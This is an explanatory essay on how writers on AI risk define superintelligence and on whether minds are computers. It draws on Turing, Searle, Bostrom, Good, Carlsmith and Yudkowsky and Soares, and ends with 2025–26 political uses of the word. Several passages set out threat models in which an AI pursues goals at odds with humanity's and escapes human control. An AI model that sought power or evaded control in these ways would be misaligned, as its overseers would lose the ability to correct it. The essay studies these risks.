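# Superintelligence in writing on AI risk: how it is defined, what it assumes about cognition, and whether minds must be computers

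## The risk argument and the idea that minds are computers

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, in the wording of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The word owes much of its currency to an argument that machines of this kind would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In its shortest form the argument runs:

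- Machines may come to exceed people in intelligence.
- People could not then control them.
- The machines' goals need not be human goals.
- So the machines could destroy humanity.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the argument to two premises before attacking it. Their "singularity claim" is that AI may reach superintelligent levels, at which point humans lose control. The "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of intelligence can go along with any goal. The online post that announced the paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, connects these premises to the conclusion by adding that such a machine might have a goal at odds with human existence. The conclusion concerns only what could happen, and further argument would be needed to show how likely it is.

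Although none of these steps mentions a brain, disputes about them tend to become disputes about whether the mind is a computer. Some doubters hold that computers cannot think and so cannot outthink people. Some defenders answer that the brain is a physical mechanism, so another mechanism could do the same things. Both claims are hard to judge without knowing what it would mean for a mind to be a computer.

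### Turing machines and what they can do

The standard account of computation comes from a 1936 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. The paper describes an imaginary machine with an endless tape of cells, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The scanner can write a symbol, erase one, or move one cell left or right. A finite table determines what the machine does next and which state it enters, based on its current state and the symbol it is reading.

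Suppose the tape holds a row of strokes standing for a number, with the scanner at the left end. A two-line table is enough to add one to this number. If the scanner reads a stroke, it moves right and the machine stays in the same state; if it reads a blank, it writes a stroke and the machine stops. The machine doesn't need to know what a number is to follow this table.

Turing proved that one Turing machine, the universal machine, can mimic any other if its tape carries a coded copy of the other machine's table of instructions. An ordinary laptop can do the same until it runs out of memory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*.

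Turing modeled all this on a human computer, which in 1936 meant someone who did calculations for a living. The Church-Turing thesis, also named after the American logician Alonzo Church, is that a Turing machine can carry out any method such a person could follow by rote. A rote method consists of finitely many exact instructions, finishes in finitely many steps, needs only paper and pencil, and demands no insight or ingenuity. Logicians hardly dispute the thesis. Church, Turing and others tried to make the idea of a rote method precise in quite different ways, and all their attempts picked out the same set of mathematical functions.

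Philosophers have often overstated this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, neither the thesis nor anything that Turing or Church proved implies that a Turing machine can simulate a brain. That conclusion requires a separate claim about physics, usually called the physical Church-Turing thesis. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish a modest version, which covers only physical systems that compute, from a bold version, which holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. They regard both as open empirical hypotheses. Possible counterexamples include machines that would exploit extreme spacetimes to finish infinitely many steps in a finite time, and true randomness, since no Turing machine can generate an endless, truly random sequence.

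The worry is probably less serious for brains than the word "open" suggests. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, sees little reason to believe that neural mechanisms, which are small and occupy a small region of space, have access to such exotic physics. A useful simulation of a noisy brain only has to get the probabilities right, so individual random events can turn out differently than they do in the original.

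### Thinking as computation

The computational theory of mind is the view that thinking is a kind of computation carried out by the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces its prehistory to Thomas Hobbes, who speculated in the 17th century that a suitably organized mechanism could perform the simple operations that make up thought. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used Turing's work to propose that networks of neurons compute.

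Defenders of the theory that minds are computers mean it literally, but they do not have to hold that the brain contains a tape or that anyone could program it like a laptop. They can allow for finite memory, parallel operations and some randomness, all of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as acceptable departures from Turing's design. The objection that a brain is nothing like a desktop computer therefore mostly does not apply to their view.

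Hilary Putnam brought the theory into philosophy in 1967, as part of an account of what pain is. A rival account held that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) argued that a defender of this view has to find a physical state that mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials capable of pain all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could ever be in. The brain-state theory is also supposed to cover every other mental state. If hunger, for example, is a different physical state in an octopus than in a mammal, the brain-state theory is false, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists.

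His own hypothesis was that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, whatever the chemistry of that state. He described the organism with a table like Turing's, but added sensory inputs and motor outputs and had the table give probabilities for what comes next. On this view, being capable of pain means having the right kind of table, and being in pain means receiving certain inputs, normally from sensors that signal damage, to which the organism's own ordering of preferences gives a strongly negative value.

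This is an early form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of its material. It rests on what philosophers call multiple realizability, the idea that the same mental state can occur in different materials. If a mental state can occur in both a mammal's neurons and the very different nervous system of an octopus, it might also occur in silicon. Functionalism is separate from the computational theory. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking is computation over sentences in an inner language, and someone can accept that without accepting that a state's role is what makes it a belief.

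Newell and Simon, two founders of AI research, put forward a hypothesis aimed more directly at engineering in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. It concerns what they called physical symbol systems. Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into expressions. It also has processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. An expression can designate an object, meaning that the system can use the expression to affect the object or can behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate a process, which the system then carries out.

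The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a system like this "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "sufficient" Newell and Simon meant that a large enough symbol system could be organized to show general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence, people included, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. They defined general intelligent action as behavior that suits the system's ends and adapts to its environment, with the same scope as human action and within some limits of speed and complexity. This definition does not include understanding or experience. They granted that the hypothesis could be false. One half could also be true without the other, since sufficiency is about what engineers could build and necessity is partly about what people are.

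Neural networks, on which most current AI runs, look quite different. A network consists of nodes, each with a numerical activation. To find the activation of a node, the computer multiplies the activation of every node that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed function:

$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

A learning algorithm trains a neural network to recognize a face or finish a sentence by adjusting its weights little by little until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes the rules for these tasks. An engineer can usually point to the line that encodes a given rule in a rule-following program, but whatever corresponds to that rule in a trained network, if anything does, is spread across many weights.

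Symbolic programs and neural networks both compute. Neural networks multiply and add, which are rote operations of the kind Turing analyzed, and engineers routinely run them on digital computers. A digital computer is itself a network of logic gates, and McCulloch and Pitts first studied such networks as idealized neurons. The success of neural networks challenges the view that thought is explicit rule-following. It also challenges the "necessary" half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis, at least if the networks contain nothing like their expressions. But the computational theory of mind is broad enough to include both designs.

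### Strong AI, weak AI and cognitivism

Searle (1990), an opponent of the idea that minds are computers, separates the claims in this area most usefully. His lecture to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, began by asking whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a computer program, and whether a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain.

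He gave a name to each "yes." Strong AI is the view that "all there is to having a mind is having a program." Weak AI is the view that brain processes and mental processes "can be simulated computationally." Cognitivism is the view that "the brain is a digital computer." (Philosophers also use "cognitivism" for an unrelated position in ethics.)

Searle rejected strong AI because, as his Chinese room thought experiment was meant to show, manipulating symbols does not supply their meaning. He accepted weak AI, arguing that a computer can simulate a brain in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He thought this followed trivially from Church's thesis, but that thesis is about rote methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis cites a later version of his passage as an example of this mistake. He may well have been right about simulation,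 but the support has to come from physics and neuroscience.

In the lecture, Searle argued that no fact about the brain could make cognitivism true, which is a different objection from calling it false. On his account, something is a digital computer if its parts can be treated as 0s and 1s, and an ingenious enough observer can treat almost anything that way. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall had the same structure as the program. Putnam had already conceded a similar point in passing, that everything is one of his probabilistic machines under some description.

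Searle allowed that a stricter definition of computation, one that requires the right causal relations among a program's states, might avoid the conclusion that a wall runs a program. But he thought a deeper problem would remain, because being a symbol is not a physical feature of an object. A carburetor can be brass or steel, but nobody could make one out of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer could in principle be made of trained pigeons, since it only requires something that an observer can read as symbols.

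Philosophers who think that a system's causal organization settles what it computes reject this last step, and the disagreement continues. It matters less here than one might expect, because Searle held the same view of manufactured computers. Müller's *Philosophy of AI* quotes his remark that the electrical changes belong to the machine but "the computation is in the eye of the beholder." If he is right, a laptop computes only relative to its users, but it can still process a payroll.

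Piccinini makes a different point against easy arguments for cognitivism. A program can simulate a storm, but that is no reason to call the storm a computer. Even if the bold physical thesis were true and covered brains, it would also cover storms, so it would imply nothing about thinking in particular. Whether the brain computes, in a sense that explains mental abilities, is an empirical question about the brain.

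"Weak AI" has a second meaning, which causes much confusion. AI textbooks often use it for the thesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, without reference to simulating a brain. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that both ideas appear in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence, which gave the field its name. The proposal first gives the goal as describing every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it, and later as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

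### Three claims and a chess program

Since the old labels are ambiguous, it helps to have new ones:

- The constitution claim: running the right program is all there is to having a mind. This is Searle's strong AI.
- The simulation claim: a computer could reproduce the input-output behavior of a human brain, whether or not the result is a mind. This is close to Searle's weak AI.
- The performance claim: some machine could match or exceed what people achieve at cognitive tasks, by whatever means. The textbook sense of weak AI is its nearest relative.

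Cognitivism is a fourth claim, about how the brain works. Someone can accept the simulation claim and deny cognitivism, just as nearly everyone accepts that computers can simulate storms but denies that storms work by computing. Someone can also accept the simulation claim and deny the constitution claim, as Searle did. The simulation claim supports the performance claim, because a machine that reproduced a person's behavior at a usable speed would at least match that person. The performance claim doesn't support the simulation claim, because a machine can beat people at a task such as chess without simulating a person.

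Goethe called chess a touchstone of human intelligence. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and people could tell who had won without deciding whether Deep Blue had a mind. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, uses a chess computer as an example of a device probably too simple to have thoughts about anything in its own right. Deep Blue played by searching through far more positions than any grandmaster considers, not by simulating Kasparov's brain. A faithful simulation of Kasparov would have been a poor way to beat him, since it would only break even with him on average.

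Simulated rain doesn't make anything wet, but Rapaport observes that a program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, whatever its quality. By the same reasoning, a chess program really plays chess rather than merely simulating it. Much AI research works on this assumption. Müller distinguishes classical AI, which set out to model human intelligence as computation and then recreate it, from technical AI, a collection of computer-science methods for such things as perception, planning and action. An engineer can use those methods without any theory of what a mind is.

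Chess is a single closed game, though, and a superintelligence would have to outdo people in almost every domain. Deep Blue's victory doesn't rule out that some tasks can only be done the way the brain does them, or that a machine able to do everything people do would have to have a mind. Someone who rejects the constitution claim might therefore have grounds to doubt the performance claim as well, but would have to argue for them separately. Does the notion of superintelligence depend on the claim that a mind is a running program, that a computer could reproduce what a brain does, or only that some machine could outperform people?

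## What writers mean by superintelligence

Nearly all published definitions of superintelligence compare what a machine achieves with what people achieve, and leave open what goes on inside the machine. Some writers require it to outperform any one person, while others require it to outperform all of humanity together. They also differ about the range of tasks and the size of the margin. For the risk argument, it also matters whether a superintelligence has to be an agent with goals, and whether the definition restricts how anyone could build it.

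### From Good to Aguirre

The British statistician I. J. Good started the modern discussion of superintelligence with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." The word "all" matters to his argument because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion," which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

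Good compared the machine with one person at a time. But whole industries build computers, and a machine could outclass every individual engineer without matching all of them together. His intelligence explosion therefore needs either a great many copies of the machine or a stricter definition that compares the machine with large groups of people.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry," to learn by reinforcement, somewhat as a child does, and to handle ordinary language well enough that its instructor could teach it quickly. He left all this out of his definition, which only requires a machine, and he declined to guess what principles later machines would use. Starting from a published estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million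 times as much, a "megakeynes," though he admitted he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

Three decades later, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as any intellect, machine or not, that is "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field." The fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that could only do mathematics would not qualify. The definition "leaves open how the superintelligence is implemented," which could be as a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious.

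Most people now cite the definition in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes the phrase "virtually all domains of interest." Bostrom called this definition "noncommittal" about implementation and subjective experience because he was interested in what would cause a superintelligence and what it would do, and he left the metaphysics of mind for later. The words "virtually all" leave a small gap in Good's argument, since machine design could in principle be one of the exceptions. That would be an odd exception, but anyone who combines Good's argument with Bostrom's definition has to rule it out separately.

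Bostrom's forecasts were less neutral than his definition. To estimate when computers would be powerful enough, his 1998 paper multiplied the number of neurons in a brain by the synapses per neuron, the signals per second and the bits per signal:

$$10^{11} \times (5\times 10^{3}) \times 10^{2} \times 5 \approx 2.5\times 10^{17}$$

He rounded this to $10^{17}$ operations per second and treated it as close to an upper limit. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared the retina with the computing that robots need to detect edges, and arrived at only $10^{14}$. The best supercomputers would reach the capacity of a brain between 2004 and 2008 on the lower figure, and between 2015 and 2024 on the higher one. All of this assumes that a simplified artificial neuron can preserve whatever matters about a real one, which is very nearly the simulation claim. Someone who rejects that assumption can't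 rely on the forecast but can still accept the definition of superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "superintelligence" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to mean a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem. They exclude problems where people already do about as well as anything could, such as tic-tac-toe. They use "steering" to mean choosing actions that bring about some outcome, so their definition comes closer than the others to requiring an agent.

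In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone combined, and a prohibition would start to apply at very different points depending on which is meant.

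Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded that institute, is clearer about this in his own writing. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre (2025) reserves the word for AI that far surpasses human capabilities across all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise," whether in generality, quality, speed or some other respect. As a minimum, he suggests imagining many AI systems, each more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. He thinks dealing with them would be like negotiating with a more advanced civilization.

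| | Better than whom | At what | By how much | Needs goals? | How built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any individual | All intellectual activities | Far | No | A machine |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much | No | Open |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly | No | Open |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Any human | Almost all prediction and steering | Much | Nearly | Open |
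| Statement, 2025 | "All humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly | No | AI |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Humanity's combined experts | All domains | Far | No | AI |

No writer in this table gives a unit for the margin or makes goals an outright requirement. A system that only answered questions could in principle satisfy Bostrom's definition if its answers were good enough, although answering "how do I win this election?" takes much the same planning ability that an agent would need. The risk argument therefore needs separate support for its claim about what the machine wants, because the word "superintelligence" doesn't imply anything about wants.

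### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent," as Pablo and Leo put it in *Quality superintelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

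Speed is the easiest of these to picture. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom estimated that electronic components could be ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A simulated person would not be ten million times faster, because a computer needs more than one step to imitate one signal between neurons. Based on Bostrom's 1998 figures, a computer performing $10^{17}$ operations per second would run a simulated brain at roughly normal speed if the high estimate of the computation required is right, and about a thousand times faster if Moravec's estimate is right.

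A collective superintelligence gains ability by adding members or organizing them better, and it does best on tasks that split into parts. The reading-group notes use the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would finish only a bit sooner than one person. This suggests that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable crowd can. The obvious exception is that a crowd brings different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system might be able to vary its approach too.

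People disagree about whether adding researchers leads to more discoveries. One commenter on the notes argued that the number of important scientific discoveries barely depends on the number of scientists, because the community cannot absorb most of what its members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries first. Neither side had data that could separate the two explanations. If the first commenter is right, a million artificial researchers would run into the same bottleneck as a million human ones, unless they were much better at absorbing each other's work. They might be, since *Superintelligence 5* lists shared memories among the possible advantages of digital minds.

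Bostrom explained quality superintelligence by analogy with the difference between people and other animals, and between people with and without particular cognitive abilities. Presumably no number of chimpanzees would arrive at calculus, however long they had. It is a separate and harder question whether anything could surpass people in the way that people surpass chimpanzees. Bostrom held that the three forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach," the tasks each can carry out itself, but share the same "indirect reach," because each could eventually build the others. This assumes that qualitatively better minds are possible.

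### AGI, savants and dangerous AI without the word

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that is roughly as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Aguirre complains that nobody has defined it well, and mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it by contract as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. His own "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, learns new skills and applies them in new fields. No single person can do this, though a large collection of top experts could if someone could combine them into one mind.

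This puts Aguirre's AGI about where other people put superintelligence. A machine well above the best expert in every field, but still short of humanity's experts working together, would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's 1998 definition and a very good AGI by Aguirre's. People who disagree about how soon superintelligence will follow AGI may have different thresholds in mind for the two terms.

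Transformative AI, unlike superintelligence, is defined by its effects on the world. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced the concept in 2016 to describe AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A large number of unremarkable systems could together meet this definition, but a superintelligence that nobody ever switched on would not.

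A savant system far surpasses people in a single domain. Chess programs are the standard example, and Aguirre's list of narrow AI also includes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Savants meet none of the definitions in the table, but they are not necessarily safe. A system that was superhuman only at designing pathogens would be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

For this reason the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does without the word in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and asks instead about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Those models are reasonably accurate about what gaining and keeping power over people would involve.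 Carlsmith requires much less breadth than Bostrom, since a system could have all three properties and still be bad at poetry, but he adds the requirement that it plan in pursuit of objectives. This seems the better starting point for the risk argument because it names the abilities that would make control difficult, and anyone can dispute them one at a time.

### Some hard cases

A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any human, but it meets none of the definitions because arithmetic is only one domain. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, doesn't meet them either, because three domains are still too few. Nobody has given a rule for counting domains. The lack of one doesn't matter in these cases, but it would for a machine that was superhuman at all scientific and technical work and useless with people. Bostrom's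 1998 definition excludes such a machine because it mentions social skills, but his 2014 definition could be read either way, depending on what "virtually all" means.

Large companies are harder to rule out as superintelligences. An aircraft manufacturer designs machines that no individual could design, and it also does its own accounts and marketing. In 1998 Bostrom gave two reasons for not counting companies or the scientific community as superintelligences: they are not intellects, and they do many things much worse than a single brain. For example, "you can't have a real-time conversation with 'the scientific community'." The second reason is stronger. *Superintelligence 5* adds that if someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the chain can respond only as fast as the employee on the spot. The organization's combined intelligence can help only through arrangements made beforehand.

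The first reason is a little awkward for a definition meant to be neutral about what is inside the system. If "intellect" means something with a mind, a critic such as Searle could deny that any computer qualifies, whatever it achieved. Bostrom can hardly have meant that, since he left consciousness open in the same passage. He seems to have meant something that acts as a unit. Sixteen years later he accepted collective superintelligence, but he required it to vastly outperform any *current* cognitive system. That excludes every existing company, because each is itself a current cognitive system.

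A person sped up a thousandfold would do a year's thinking in under nine hours and a forty-year career in about two weeks. She fits the definition in Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, another of the forum's reference entries, which only requires doing what a *typical* human mind can do, much faster. She would beat everyone alive on anything with a deadline. But if she has no gift for mathematics, forty years of effort might leave her well behind a good mathematician who has had five, and she would not be much smarter than the best human brains in that field. So speed superintelligence, one of Bostrom's three forms, does not always satisfy his general definition, at least on one reading of it. He could reply that performance includes how long something takes. Aguirre makes that explicit by listing speed among the ways to outperform people, though under Aguirre's definition a single sped-up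 person would still have to beat the world's experts together.

The leading AI models of late 2026 outperform most specialists at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but are still unreliable at some work that ordinary employees can do. Because of this unevenness, they don't qualify as superintelligent under any definition in the table. One American definition outside the table already includes them, and another probably would.

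### Is the definition too vague to reason from?

Critics of Bostrom's book have often complained that he never says what intelligence is. He defines superintelligence as outperforming people at everything that takes intelligence, but doesn't explain what that ability consists of. The meaning of the word can therefore shift during an argument, from doing well on cognitive tasks, to being able to redesign oneself, to being able to talk a guard into unlocking a door. And if "superintelligent" means "better at everything that matters," the claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity is true by definition.

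Defining superintelligence by performance doesn't seem to require a theory of what produces the performance. People could tell that Deep Blue was better than Kasparov at chess without a theory of chess talent. Each step of the risk argument also requires only some of the abilities that make up superintelligence. Good's intelligence explosion requires skill at designing machines, and escaping human control requires something like the abilities Carlsmith lists. Anyone who doubts a step can ask which ability it requires and whether a machine could have that ability to the required degree.

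Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) makes the notion of superintelligence precise enough to criticize by narrowing the question to whether an agent could rapidly improve its predictions by rewriting itself. Using a mathematical model of a reasoning agent, Benthall argues that self-modification alone runs into limits, because better prediction also takes data.

The complaint still applies to arguments that rest on the superlative alone. Defining a superintelligence as extremely persuasive does not make extreme persuasiveness possible. If the limit of persuasion is not far above the best human salesperson, more intelligence will not get past it, just as it cannot improve on perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for such limits in their definition, so they need to argue that the dangerous abilities are not limited in this way. Some writers prefer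 to define intelligence first, for instance as success in reaching goals, and then define superintelligence in terms of it.

### The word in business and politics

Companies also adopted the word. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found a startup called Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $30 billion in February 2025 although it had no product. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He meant something like a very capable assistant that helps users with their own aims, which is far less than an AI comparable to a more advanced civilization.

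Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, uses "superintelligence" in its older, more alarming sense. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes him doubting that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field." The number is hard to interpret because, although a machine can be a thousand times faster than a person, nobody has a scale on which "a thousand times smarter" has a clear meaning.

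Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered something closer to a test in a podcast interview in December 2025. He suggested that a system is superintelligent when it can do a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large scientific laboratory than any person can, even with AI to help. Good had predicted that people and machines in close partnership would do the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine existed, and he thought chess players could already benefit from such a partnership. Altman's test is in effect met when the human partner no longer adds anything. The test has practical problems, since no country is likely to try an AI as president, and people judge presidents partly by values on which they disagree.

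American politicians then gave the word two more meanings within about a week. On September 22, 2026, President Trump proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence," and "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). On September 29 he signed an executive order to replace the old term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of "the Era of Super Intelligence."

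The order uses "Super Intelligence" for whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition doesn't mention human ability, so it includes spam filters, AlphaZero and every chatbot. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, advised clients that the order changes the terminology but not the scope of existing law. The order also requires the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a new statutory definition within 60 days, a deadline that passed at the end of November.

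On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

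The Associated Press report, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the first half of the definition as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability," which is what most readers would expect. But the summary includes the word "match," which lowers the bar to about the level of AGI or below. It also asks for a broad range of tasks, where Bostrom asked for virtually all of them. In 2025 Aguirre already classed advanced language models as performing at an average human level across many tasks, so a court that took the summary literally might well find that companies had been selling superintelligence for years. The second half of the definition is much better. Like Carlsmith's criteria, it identifies systems by the power they could take from people, and a machine could meet it without being good at everything. Cappelletti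 considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, so the wording may never be tested.

Some officials have refused the new name. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence." Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it, which is closer to Bostrom's use of the term. Giella read federal agency websites and found mixed usage. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects on its list had "AI" in their names.

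James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), had already argued that the word serves political ends. He says talk of an overwhelming future machine distracts from the harms AI does now and makes the companies building AI look like the only people competent to manage it. Trump's order is strong evidence that the word is useful as promotion. It renamed the technology without changing it, and the White House said the new name better conveys the technology's "promise, potential" and growing capabilities. But people with opposite aims also find the word useful. Sanders uses it to argue for a ban, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed his bill, apparently against their employers' interests. These motives are a good reason to ask which definition a speaker has in mind, but they have no bearing on whether anyone could build a machine that meets Bostrom's definition.

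## Intelligence as success in reaching goals

Most writers on AI risk identify intelligence by its effects. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how people identify engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but each turns some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, whether or not it contains a learning module, a deliberation module or any other particular part.

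### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into prediction, or anticipating what one will observe, and steering, in the same sense as in their definition of superintelligence. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than nearly any investor. The chess program Stockfish steers games toward positions in which it has won.

Predictions can be scored objectively, but the scoring rule must be chosen carefully. Suppose the evidence supports an 80 percent chance of a blue sky and a 20 percent chance of a grey one. If engineers reward an AI in proportion to the probability it assigned to the true outcome, an honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a forecast of 100 percent blue earns 0.8. (The supplement gives 0.64 for the honest forecast, which omits the second product.) This scheme trains the AI to be falsely certain. Rewarding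 the logarithm of the probability solves the problem. The honest forecast then averages about −0.50, a forecast of 99 percent blue averages about −0.93, and a forecast of 100 percent blue scores negative infinity the first time the sky is grey. Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether the color of the sky and the wetness of the ground are treated as one question or two.

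Good predictors with the same information tend to agree because they are predicting the same world, but agents that are good at steering toward their goals may have different goals. Two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, will each use that skill to defeat the other. More data and computing power can correct a mistaken prediction, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they will not by themselves correct a goal that people dislike. Whether a highly intelligent agent would come to question its own goals is a separate dispute.

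They support the division with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or acts as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the agent prefers it. The original theorem takes the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage later derived them as well. The theorem describes behavior, so it doesn't imply that the agent has separate parts for beliefs and preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that real systems mix the two. Predicting the physical world well can require experiments, and an experimenter may have to change plans partway through, for example after discovering that the experiment needs stronger magnets. They conclude that nobody can make a superintelligence safe just by building one that only predicts.

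An amateur who plays Stockfish can't predict its moves, because that would take equal skill, but can predict that it will win. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of a machine that steers the real world. As it becomes more capable, they expect its actions to become harder to predict and its success to become easier to predict. But the amateur is confident because Stockfish has a long record of winning at chess, and a new machine in a new domain has no such record.

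Defining intelligence by its effects does not explain what produces them. *Safe Superintelligence*, a chapter from the technical publisher Manning, discusses the mistake of treating definitions and benchmarks as explanations. Saying that the chess program Stockfish wins because it steers chess games well only repeats that it wins. An explanation would describe how it searches through positions and evaluates them, and would also make clear why it is no use at poker. Expecting a machine's success to carry over to very different tasks requires this kind of explanation, or at least evidence that success at one task goes with success at the others.

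### From seventy definitions to one formula

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell counts a machine as intelligent insofar as we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. He thinks engineers should instead aim to build machines whose actions we can expect to achieve *our* objectives. His argument requires that a machine could be very good at achieving its own objectives and bad at achieving ours.

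*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions, many of them from psychologists and AI researchers. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a longer paper from the same year, condenses their common features into a similar definition: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Many psychologists define intelligence by listing abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and allow that a machine might get the same effect from abilities that people lack.

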